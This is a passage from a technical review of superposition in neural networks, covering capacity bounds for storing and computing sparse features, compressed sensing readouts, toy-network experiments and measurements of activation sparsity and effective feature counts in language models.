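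If a wider layer uses all its extra room for more features, the number that can be active at once doesn't grow. Substituting the maximum number of features, d = e^(mμ²/4), into the limit on active features, m/(8 ln d), gives 1/(2μ²), which doesn't depend on the width m. For μ = 0.1, the limit is 50 active features.

A layer can fit a very large dictionary of features. If one draws ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, each direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.08. For 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the average is about 0.16. The directions in the wider layer interfere less, even though there are a hundred million times as many of them and the layer is only about eleven times as wide. According to the formula, about 34 of the ten trillion features could be active together, compared with 8 of the 100,000.

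Arranging the feature directions more carefully can't reduce the typical noise by much. Shi and colleagues give a classical bound for directions of length 1: their average squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). When d is much larger than m, this bound is close to 1/m, which random directions already reach. A careful arrangement can reduce the largest overlap, but this has little effect on typical inputs and matters mainly for a guarantee that covers every input.

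### What each readout can guarantee

The estimate of 44 allows errors on rare, unlucky combinations of features. If the readout must work for every combination of up to k features, the number of neurons needed depends on which readout is used. The last two rows of the table leave out constant factors.

| Readout | Inputs covered | Neurons needed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| inner product and threshold | most inputs with k active features | 8k ln d | random directions, independent of which features are active |
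| one linear map | every input with up to k active features | between (k²/ln k) × ln(d/k) and k² ln d | strengths between −1 and 1, fixed permitted error |
| sparse optimisation | every input with up to k active features | k ln(d/k) | known directions that nearly preserve lengths, little other noise |

Random directions can give accurate readouts for most inputs but not for every input. In the example with 4,096 neurons and 100,000 features, the largest few overlaps between one readout's direction and those of other features are each about 0.06. Switching on the nine features with the largest overlaps together therefore pushes the readout past one half, while a random selection of 44 features almost never does.

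In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that about k² ln d neurons are enough for a single linear map. They choose random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so the errors from k active features total at most ε, even if they all have the same sign. With ε = 1/2, this argument needs 16k² ln d neurons, so 4,096 neurons are enough for 4 active features instead of 44. Guaranteeing 44 this way would take about 357,000 neurons, more than one per feature.

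Some arrangements of directions work better than random ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study arrangements in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount. They prove that, if features are on/off and at most about √m/2 are active, a bias and a ReLU can identify the active ones on every input. For 4,096 neurons and 100,000 features, that limit would be 33, if an arrangement of exactly that size exists. For random inputs, they prove a limit of the same form as m/(8 ln d). However, the proof requires small overlaps between all pairs of directions, and random directions do not meet this condition at these sizes.

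Garg and colleagues' lower bound is harder to prove because the readout for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself.

1. Make a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal has to be close to 1. As the readouts and directions have only m dimensions, the table has rank at most m.
2. By a theorem of Alon, a large table with a diagonal near 1 and small entries everywhere else has a high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
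3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, turns this into a count. If every large group contains an interfering pair, there are so many such pairs that one readout must have at least 2k interfering features.
4. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction. Switching on those k together produces an error above ε.

The proof requires the error ε to be larger than √5 × k^1.5/√d. With d = 100,000 features and ε just under one half, it covers up to k = 17 active features. The bound also has an unknown constant, so it shows how the required width grows but not how wide a particular layer must be.

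Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to on/off features and to readouts with a bias and an activation function. A ReLU therefore doesn't avoid the quadratic growth if the readout has to work for every input. The limit of 44 was higher because it left out the worst inputs, not because of the threshold.

For text, the estimate for typical inputs seems more realistic, because nobody picks the active features to cause the most interference. But the estimate assumes that which features are active is unrelated to their directions, and training breaks this assumption. In the network trained on Wikipedia words, related words had similar directions, so their contributions to one another's readouts had the same sign instead of cancelling. This often helped, but it could also do harm, such as when most of a group of related features is active and the readout has to detect that one is missing.

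### Thresholds and total error

A threshold greatly reduces the total squared error. At k = 44, the noise on each readout is only about 0.1, but the squared errors of all 100,000 readouts add up to about 1,070, while the squared values of the 44 active features add up to 44. The reconstruction is therefore mostly noise without a threshold. If the features are on/off, a threshold of one half makes it exactly right nearly every time.

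Choosing better readout directions does not fix this. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout explains at most a share m/d of their variance. This limit is 1/2 for two features in one unit, as in the earlier example, and 4% for 100,000 features in 4,096 neurons, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the layer holds too many features for a later layer to tell which are active.

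### Sparse optimisation

Compressed sensing avoids quadratic growth by searching for the active features instead of reading each one separately. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce exactly the observed activation vector, the standard method, basis pursuit, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Such a list tends to have few nonzero entries. Candès, Donoho and others proved in the 2000s that about k ln(d/k) neurons are enough for this method to recover every input with up to k active features exactly, whatever the strengths of those features.

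With 100,000 features, raising k from 10 to 100 multiplies this requirement by 7.5. It multiplies k² ln d by 100.

The guarantee depends on the feature directions. In one common version, every combination of up to 2k features must produce an activation vector of nearly the expected length (the "restricted isometry" property). Otherwise two different sets of active features could produce almost the same vector, and no readout could distinguish them. Random directions have this property with high probability if there are enough neurons. Well-spread directions can still lack it, as the three directions at 120 degrees showed. Shi and colleagues note that applying the guarantee to a trained network would require checking that the network has this property.

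The search also takes many steps, and a single layer of a network can perform only one. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative searches of this type over several layers. If they do so in practice, a language model might use features that are too crowded for a linear readout. Ordinary sparse autoencoders would then miss some of these features, because they compute theirs in one step from a linear map. Vompa acknowledges that this is speculative.

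Vompa tested whether more steps help on real activations by comparing ordinary sparse autoencoders, which keep the 32 most active features, with versions that use an iterative encoder. Matching pursuit, one of the iterative methods, finds the feature that best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 32 times. In a layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.10, from 1.98. Matching pursuit raised it by 0.04. But the other iterative method, which adjusts all the features together and keeps the largest, raised it by 0.13 after 16 rounds. In the image model CLIP, both iterative methods explained about 76% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary autoencoder.

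More steps therefore don't guarantee a better reconstruction. Vompa attributes the difference between the two models to how much the active features within each model differ in strength.

### Trained directions compared with random ones

These estimates would be of little use if trained networks arranged their features very differently from random directions. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared trained features with random directions. They used 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model, and treated the columns as feature directions. For each matrix, they divided the average squared interference under the best linear readout by the lowest value possible for any matrix of the same shape.

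The squared noise in random matrices was within 0.05% of the minimum, while in all 40 trained matrices it was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. In the formula for random directions, 20% more squared noise would lower the limit from 44 active features to 37, so by this measure the random estimate is only slightly optimistic. The worst case differed more, because in every trained matrix some feature became impossible to recover by any linear rule and threshold at 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random matrix.

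The excess interference seems to come from what the language model has learned. When Borobia and colleagues examined autoencoders trained on a copy of a model with random weights, the interference was within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers. This doesn't show whether the directions in a sparse autoencoder are the model's own features.

Training can also produce arrangements that are much worse for a linear readout. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons on one family of tasks. Networks trained to minimise squared error ended up with 19 to 32 times the minimum interference. Those trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, came within 0.02% of the minimum.

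## Is the limit lower when a layer must compute with its features?

The limits in the last section apply to a layer that only stores feature values for something else to read. Most layers also compute new features from old ones, such as "a French text about law" from "French" and "law". Researchers call this computation in superposition when the layer computes more new features than it has neurons. If only about two features are active at once, a layer can store vastly more features than it can compute. When more are active, interference between the stored values can become the tighter limit.

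### Preserving a value and producing a new one

Take two on/off features, A and B. To preserve them, a layer has to let a readout recover each one. To compute their AND, it has to produce a value that is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can't do this exactly, even if A and B have a neuron each. Its best attempt, A/2 + B/2 − 1/4, gives −1/4 when neither is on, 1/4 when one is and 3/4 when both are, so it is off by 1/4 every time. A single ReLU neuron gives the exact answer:

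ReLU(A + B − 1).

But 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, so a layer with one such neuron for every pair would need 50 million neurons.

### Neurons that listen to random subsets

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, if few features are active at once.

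1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1. Each possible connection exists with a small probability s.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. After the ReLU, it outputs the number of its features that are on, minus one, so it fires only if at least two are on.
3. To read the AND of A and B, average the activations of the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are a million neurons and s = 0.01. Each feature connects to about 10,000 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 100. On average, one of those 100 is also connected to any given third feature. If A and B are the only active features, all 100 of their shared neurons output 1, so the readout, which averages them, is also 1. If A is active with an unrelated feature C instead, only about one of the 100 neurons has two active features, so the readout is 0.01 instead of 0. Each neuron is shared by about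 5,000 pairs, but averaging keeps the false signals from other pairs small.

The dilution depends on sparsity. With k active features in total, the average readings for the pair A and B are:

| Active features (k) | A and B both on | Only one of them on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

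The middle column is the worst because a shared neuron already has one active feature and needs only one more to fire. Every other active feature adds s to the reading, for a total error of (k − 1)s. With more than 26 active features, this error exceeds 1/4, and the linear guess from the two inputs is more accurate. The outputs also become less sparse than the inputs, since k active features turn on k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for k = 2 and 435 for k = 30.

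These figures are averages. In the worst of the roughly 500 billion ways to combine a pair with a third feature, the third feature is connected to about 14 of the pair's 100 shared neurons, compared with an average of one. Hänni and colleagues want a guarantee for every input with at most k active features, so they let each pair share more neurons. For a fixed k and a permitted error ε, they need on the order of (log d)⁸/ε² neurons.

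This grows more slowly than any power of d, but it is still large in practice. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, and if the unstated constant is 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. The construction proves that sharing neurons between pairs requires fewer neurons when there are enough features, but it gives little indication of how many features are enough.

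### Overlapping inputs and several layers

In this example, each input feature arrives separately. Inside a network, the inputs usually overlap too, so each neuron must compute from noisy readouts of them. Hänni and colleagues prove that about √d/ε² neurons are enough in that case, ignoring logarithmic factors (their abstract gives a larger figure, d^(2/3)).

A second difficulty is that the errors of one layer become input errors for the next. To stop these errors from growing, Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each computing layer, which pushes values near 0 back towards 0 and values near 1 back towards 1. A network with about d^(2/3) × k² neurons per layer can then imitate a logical circuit that is d features wide and many layers deep, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this last result is only a proof sketch.

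The correction works only if the features are on/off and the noise is small to begin with. If a threshold separates the "on" readings from the "off" readings but the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, then in some cases no further layer makes the AND of two features separable.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every AND readable. Suppose the weights follow a standard normal distribution and the neurons have no biases. For features A and B, divide the neurons into those whose weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If only A is on, both groups have an average activation of 0.40. If A and B are both on, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33, because the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. A linear readout can detect the AND from the difference between the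 two averages, which is 0 when only A is on and 0.47 when both are on.

This layer was not trained to compute anything, and a language model may never use the AND of two concepts even if a probe can detect it.

### A counting limit on computed features

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit prove by counting functions that some tasks need a minimum number of neurons. One task is to compute an ordered list of ANDs, each of a specified pair of features. Another is to rearrange the features in a specified order. For these tasks, a network with m neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/ln m features.

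1. Fix a set of D pairs. They can appear in the output list in D! different orders, and each order is a different function.
2. The same architecture has to be able to compute every one of these functions after a change of weights. Two different functions can't have identical weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(D!) bits, which is roughly D × log₂(D/2.72).
3. A layer that takes m numbers and returns m numbers has m² weights. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the total number of bits is proportional to m².
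4. D log D therefore can't exceed a constant times m², which limits D to a constant times m²/log m.

A layer of 4,096 neurons with 8 bits per weight has 134 million bits in total, enough to compute at most about 6.3 million outputs. Under the storage limit from the last section, k < m/(8 ln d), the same layer could store about 10¹¹¹ features if only two were ever active together. Adler and Shavit emphasise this exponential gap between storing and computing.

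But the gap depends on the number of active features staying fixed and very small. If each feature is active with probability 0.0001, the same layer can store only about 397,000 features before interference makes its readouts fail, well below the counting argument's limit of 6.3 million. With these numbers, the counting limit is the lower one only when each feature is active on fewer than about one input in 190,000.

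The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the test inputs, because enough of the functions differ from one another on so many inputs that one can tell which function a faulty network was meant to compute. Each test input activates one of the listed pairs. Without this restriction, a network that output only zeros would be right nearly all the time.

The bound does not apply to a single fixed function. Computing the AND of all pairs in a standard order is one such function, so its weights don't have to record a choice of pairs or of order. This is why Hänni and colleagues' layer can need fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow. The readouts specify which pair is which, and the layer's width doesn't include their size.

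Much of the bound also comes from the ordering of the pairs. If only the set of pairs matters and it contains a sizeable fraction of all possible pairs, the number of bits required falls from about D log D to about D. A trained language model also computes only one function, but Adler and Shavit suggest that the argument might apply to the architecture before training, since different training texts would lead to different functions. They leave the proof open.

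They also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound, with about √D × log D neurons. In its simplest form, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both inputs connect to the whole set. Every neuron in the set computes the same AND, and the next layer averages them. (In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each input has its own set instead, and the neurons shared by two sets compute the AND of those inputs.) The simplest form works well for features that take part in few ANDs, but heavily used features need other techniques. The construction is exact, and several such layers can be stacked without accumulating errors. However, allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about k × 2ᵏ × log d. The factor k × 2ᵏ is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten.

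### Codes in networks trained on logical formulas

None of these proofs show that training finds such weights. Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, a network that learned to output the absolute value of each feature with fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues describe one method this network uses to correct errors. When a neuron wrongly raises an unrelated output, another neuron pushes that output below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to zero.

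In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for codes like those in the Adler–Shavit construction. They trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons to recognise whether at least one of eight pairs of inputs was on. Both inputs of a pair ended up with positive weights to the same few neurons. One pair used six neurons and another used four, and some neurons served both. For networks trained on enough examples, the researchers could work out nearly all the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. The network shared neurons even though it had two for every pair. The researchers attribute this to overlapping codes being far more numerous than codes without overlap, and so easier for training to find.

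In a harder test, each condition, or clause, was the AND of four of 32 inputs, and the network had to detect whether any clause was true. The researchers varied the number of clauses from 2 to 64 and the number of neurons from 16 to 64. For each clause, they counted the neurons with positive weights to all four of its inputs and to the output. Errors began when this count fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per clause, which happened roughly when there were as many clauses as neurons.

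A simple packing argument predicts where this happens. In a network with 32 neurons, about 16 have positive output weights. Each of these has 32 input weights, of which about half are positive. (If all were positive, the neuron couldn't distinguish four inputs in the same clause from four in different clauses.) This gives about 256 positive weights in total. Each pattern uses four, so there is room for 64 patterns, which is two per clause with 32 clauses and one per clause with 64. The trained networks came close to these figures.

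The match supports the idea that the networks run out of patterns, but it doesn't prove that this causes the errors. Random signs would also give each clause about two patterns in a layer with 64 neurons, because about 32 neurons have positive output weights and four random signs are all positive one time in 16. A count of two is not always evidence of a useful code. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition, because they start to fail around the point where clauses outnumber neurons. Networks could handle many more clauses when each had only two inputs.

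### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Three papers, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, give conflicting accounts of a simpler task. A network with only 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and has to output the ReLU of each one. It could compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature is positive half the time it is active, and its mean square is then 1/3, so its mean squared error when active is 1/6. The average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083.

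In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues reported a network with a lower loss than this baseline. They took it as evidence that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation in the network's design. A fixed random matrix first spread the 100 features over 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried this vector past the neurons to the output. The 100 directions were not exactly at right angles, and their inner products were typically about 0.03. A little of each feature therefore leaked into the outputs for the others, and the neurons had to compensate. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target

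ReLU(f) + Mf,

where M is a matrix of these small overlaps. The second term mixes the features linearly and has nothing to do with computing 100 ReLUs.

When they set M to zero, the advantage over the baseline disappeared for sparse inputs. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and shrank beyond that. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing, so the mixing hadn't simply helped training find a better solution. The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of the mixing. A likely reason for the advantage is that mixing makes some combinations of features matter more than others, so 50 neurons can reduce the loss by handling the 50 strongest combinations.

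The explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from M alone, and it reproduced the general pattern of losses but not the full advantage. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs. But the control with M = 0 is direct evidence against the original claim, because genuine sharing should still help on a clean target.

### Why the exponent of the loss matters

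Removing the mixing didn't make features share neurons, because sharing does little to reduce squared error. Suppose only one neuron is available for two features, and one of them is active at strength 1. The neuron can respond to only the first feature, or it can respond to both, with each output set to 1/2 whenever either feature is active.

| Arrangement | Errors when feature 1 is on | Errors when feature 2 is on | Average squared error | Average fourth power |
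|---|---|---|---|---|
| one feature served | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| neuron shared | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The squared errors are equal. With the fourth power, one error of 1 gives eight times the loss of two errors of 1/2 combined. For a general exponent q, sharing gives a loss of 2 × (1/2)^q, which is below 0.5 whenever q is greater than 2.

The same tie holds for 50 neurons and 100 features. The response of every output to every feature can be listed in a 100-by-100 table. Since all the responses pass through 50 neurons, the table has rank at most 50, and its total squared distance from the correct table (1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere) is at least 50. Ignoring half the features gives a distance of exactly 50, so no shared code can do better on inputs with a single positive feature.

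In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. All 100 features now had nearly the same error. They measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its average. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error, where the network ignored half the features, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Exponents other than 4 therefore also spread the error evenly, and the change happens between 2 and 2.5, as the two-feature example would suggest.

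### The code in the trained network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network shares its neurons among features. Each feature has strong positive weights, around 0.34, to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons, and slightly negative weights to the rest. Between 10 and 12 features share each neuron. When one feature is active, its own neurons fire and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The output weights approximately invert the input weights.

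Since only positive values make a neuron fire, each of its features turns it on about 1% of the time, and by the occupancy formula the neuron is on for about 10% of inputs. That is far below the 50% that is best for neurons that only turn on or off. The neurons here must also convey how strong a feature is, which they can do accurately only if collisions are rare.

To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to another feature's neurons. They could only test pairs of features with equally many neurons, and in every such pair the strongest output was then the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its code using only a strong weight, a weak weight and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network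 that ignores half the features. Codes the researchers designed did as well, as long as no two features shared too many neurons. So the network doesn't depend on one particular code, though the exact sizes of its weights remain partly unexplained.

This is good evidence that the network shares neurons to compute, but its advantage depends on how one measures error. A feature active alone at strength 1 produces an output of only about 0.81. If the 100 diagonal entries of the response table are 0.81 and the table's rank is at most 50, the false responses must contribute at least 66 to the squared error, which brings the total to at least 69. The fourth-power network therefore has a higher squared error than the network that ignores half the features, whose total is 50. Most of the fourth-power network's error is spread over thousands of false responses of about 0.08 each. A later layer with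 a threshold could discard most of these, but it could not restore the 50 features that the other network ignores.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite a related experiment by Gibson, which produced similar codes in a network that only has to identify which inputs are active. Gibson compares these codes to Bloom filters in the title.

The loss had the same effect in the 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained. In networks trained on squared error, a linear rule and threshold could no longer be guaranteed to recover every feature once about one feature was active. In networks trained on the fourth power of the error, this limit was about 4.5 active features at the narrowest width and 10.5 at 400 neurons, close to the 10.8 that the researchers had predicted before training. However, the advantage over an untrained random code shrank from 42% to 18% over the same range of widths.

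## How sparse are real networks, and are they near the limit?

Researchers can count the neurons that a language model activates on each token, but they have no direct way to count the active features. How close a layer is to its limit depends mainly on that second number, and a twofold difference in it changes the answer completely. Indirect evidence suggests that features compete for room in very narrow networks. This evidence comes from how a model's loss falls as the model gets wider, how a layer's activity is divided among its features, and what happens when a network gets more neurons but no more weights. Whether large language models are near the limit is still an open question.

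### Active neurons

A neuron with a ReLU is inactive when its output is exactly zero, so inactive neurons are easy to count. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted them in two language models that use squared ReLU, which squares the output of a ReLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compares ReLU with SiLU, a similar but smooth function, in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Activation function | Activations at exactly zero |
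|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | squared ReLU | 92.7% |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million | squared ReLU | 82% |
| research model, 1.5 billion | ReLU | 94.8% |
| research model, 1.5 billion | SiLU | 0.0002% |

About half of Modded-NanoGPT's activations were zero at the start of training, because a weighted sum with random weights is positive half the time. The share of zeros then rose quickly, although nothing in the training objective rewarded them. In Nemotron-H, the share hardly varied with the text. Zhu and colleagues ran 256 batches, and the lowest average share of zeros for any batch was 91.8%.

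Some of these zeros come from dead neurons, which never activate. *Stochastic activations* reports that a large fraction of neurons had input weights less than a thousandth of the usual size. If half the neurons in the ReLU model were dead, the others would be active on about 10% of tokens instead of 5%.

The neurons in most current language models do not output exact zeros. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common design is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral use. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, u and g, and outputs u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). When g is very negative, SiLU(g) is close to zero but does not reach it, so anyone measuring sparsity has to decide which activations are small enough to ignore.

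In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest fraction of activations they could set to zero while a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on nine benchmark tasks. They kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen share of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. For example, with activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and a share of 90%, the first three stay and the last two become zero. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models generally tolerated more zeros.

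The tolerated fraction also varied considerably between tasks, so it measures what a model can do without on a particular test. A neuron that represents a rare feature could be set to zero without loss of accuracy if the feature never comes up in the questions.

None of these figures gives the feature sparsity p. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, changing the activation function moved the share of active neurons from 5% to nearly 100%, although the properties of the text stayed the same. The occupancy formula for a neuron shared by r features, 1 − (1 − p)^r, determines only a combination of r and p. For Nemotron-H, where 7.3% of activations are above zero, r × p is about 0.076. That is consistent with 76 features per neuron if p = 0.001, or 760 if p = 0.0001.

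An on-off neuron that is on 7% of the time carries 0.38 bits, well below its maximum of one bit. A network of such neurons doesn't necessarily have spare capacity. The network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons needed all of its neurons, even though they were on for only about 10% of inputs.

### Active features in sparse autoencoders

The number of active features per token in a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure the true k, because the experimenter partly chooses it. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features, such as the 32 in Vompa's experiments. Others penalize activity, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer features active.

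The true number of active features could be higher or lower. Vompa's reconstructions from 32 features raised the loss of Qwen3-4B, so they missed something, possibly further active features. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several units, so 32 active units might represent fewer features. Good scores on the usual tests don't establish the true number, because autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several of these tests.

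This uncertainty matters because the number of features a layer can hold depends exponentially on k. The limit for random directions, k < m/(8 ln d), is equivalent to d < e^(m/(8k)). For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the following numbers compare this limit with the more exact bell-curve calculation with one expected false alarm.

| Active at once (k) | Features when full, simple formula | Features when full, bell curve |
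|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9 million | 130 million |
| 48 | 43,000 | 520,000 |
| 64 | 3,000 | 32,000 |
| 128 | 55 | 430 |

The simple formula allows millions of features if 32 are active at once, but fewer features than neurons if 64 are active, in which case it would be better to store each feature on its own neuron. Both counts are plausible settings for a sparse autoencoder, so we can't determine whether a layer is nearly full by putting the autoencoder's active count into the formula.

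### Unequal frequencies

The relation between d, m and p also assumes that all features are equally common, which is not true of words. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, counted tokens in four text collections, using the tokenizers of four model families. The frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the 1,000th most common token is about ten times as frequent as the 10,000th. For features, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that sparse autoencoder features' shares of a layer's total activation also followed a power law.

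Suppose 100,000 features follow the same frequency law as tokens, and an average of 30 are active on each input. The two most common features are always active, the 100th is active on 2.6% of inputs, and the last on 0.0026%. The average frequency is 0.03%, but 91% of the features are rarer than that. About 12 of the 30 active features come from the 100 most common.

For random directions, this inequality changes the limit very little, because the noise in a readout depends on how many features are active, not which ones. But if a feature is always on at the same strength, it adds the same interference to every input, and the network can subtract that with a bias. The network can also give each of the 100 most common features its own dimension. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, that leaves 3,996 dimensions for the other features. About 18 of those features are active at a time, and the typical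 noise falls from 0.086 to 0.068. A formula that uses a single p therefore underestimates how many features a well-arranged layer can hold. Toy networks tend to give common features their own dimensions, and the transcoder features that match single neurons in the Gemma models tend to be common ones.

As a layer fills up, its rarest features become unreadable first, while its common ones are still easy to read. If 60 features are active and all directions are random, each readout gives a false alarm on about one input in 50,000. The rarest feature in the example would be active on about one input in 18,000, so it would have one false alarm for every three real activations. The 100th most common feature would have one for every 3,000.

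### Loss and width

Another approach is to check whether real models' errors depend on width as superposition predicts. Liu and colleagues started with the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, using up to 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Each input had one active feature on average, with a strength between 0 and 2.

Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. With enough ordinary weight decay, the network stored only about m of the most common features. When the decay was reversed so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features, with overlaps.

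In networks with little superposition, nearly all the loss came from dropped features. A feature's mean squared value when active is 4/3, so the loss was close to 4/3 times the sum of the dropped features' probabilities of being active. The loss followed a power law in m only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law.

In networks that stored every feature, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly. The fitted exponents for the loss were 1.0, 1.01 and 0.89, respectively. This is probably because the error depends on the squared overlap between feature directions, which is typically about 1/m. The loss fell faster than 1/m only when the frequencies were very unequal, with a power-law exponent above about 1.5.

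Liu and colleagues also varied k, the average number of active features, in networks with 1,000 features. The loss rose roughly in proportion to k, and the exponent for the width m stayed the same. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to k/m, the same ratio that determines the noise for random directions.

In this relation, the average squared error keeps growing as more features become active, with no point at which the layer suddenly becomes full. The sharp limit of m/(8 ln d) comes from requiring that almost no readout give a false alarm.

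For real language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the output head, the matrix that converts a model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token, in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy. They then fitted the models' losses on four text collections with

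loss = C/m^a + constant,

using one C and one exponent a for all models, and a separate constant for each pairing of a model family with a text collection. The constant allows for the part of the loss that no width can remove, such as the unpredictability of language. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that depends on model size. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

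This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about features inside a model. The output head has at least 50,000 token directions in at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions must overlap regardless of what the other layers do. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. The fit doesn't isolate width, because wider models usually have more layers and many more parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth should shrink at a similar rate in well-proportioned models, but they acknowledge they don't know the form of that loss.

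The toy experiments suggest that the output head is far from one kind of limit. In networks that stored all their features, about m²/2 of them had small, fairly even overlaps, and any others overlapped more heavily. For a head with 4,096 dimensions, m²/2 is about 8.4 million tokens, far more than the vocabulary of any of these models. This comparison does not extend to the inner layers, which could have many more features than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

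### Effective features per neuron

Bereska and colleagues tried to measure superposition inside the layers. They run a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, add up each feature's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share sᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = e^H, with H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …).

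Four features with equal shares of the activation give an effective number of features, F, of 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

In 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and five neurons, the measure's values computed through sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with those computed from the networks' own weights. In small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences, F never rose above the number of dimensions, and their performance fell when they were compressed further. This fits the theory, because such tasks use most of their features on every input.

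The largest value in Pythia-70M was in an early feed-forward layer. About 21,000 autoencoder features were active there at some point, but many were rare, so the effective number was only 5,600. A figure caption in the same paper instead gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. That factor implies about 500 neurons, which matches the 512 coordinates of the layer's output. The layer applies its activation function to about 2,000 neurons, so 5,600 and 10,000 features would be roughly 3 and 5 per neuron.

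By the capacity formula, a layer with m = 512 and d = 5,600 would be full when about seven features are active at once, or p = 0.13%. With all 21,000 features, it would be full at about six, or p = 0.03%. If typical tokens activate more features than that, simple readouts from random directions would already make errors. Bereska and colleagues do not report how many features are active per token, which would also depend on the autoencoder's settings.

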